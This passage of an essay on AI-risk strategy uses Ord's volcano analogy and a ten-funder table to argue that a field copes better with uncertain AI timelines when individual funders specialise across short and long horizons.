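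Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible AI timeframe. He compares governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Individuals don't each have to prepare for every timeframe. People who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

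This changes whose robustness an analyst should measure. Suppose ten funders with equal budgets support a field, and nine spend everything on AI-risk work. The tenth can do the same, copy the 60/40 mix, or spend everything on long-horizon causes.

| Tenth funder's choice | AI-risk share of the field's budget | Field's horizon at a target of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-risk | 100% | 0.263 |
| 60/40 mix | 96% | 0.274 |
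| All long-horizon | 90% | 0.295 |

The long-horizon choice does the most for the robustness of the field, even though on its own it is worth only 3.90 under forecast A and misses the target. The mix can never miss the target when it is the whole budget, but it helps the field's robustness less than half as much.

Specialisation also lets people use skills and opportunities that they would waste by dividing their efforts. But it works only if they know roughly what others are doing. If all ten funders started from forecast A and maximised expected value under constant returns, they would all choose AI-risk work, each perhaps assuming that someone else was preparing for a late arrival.
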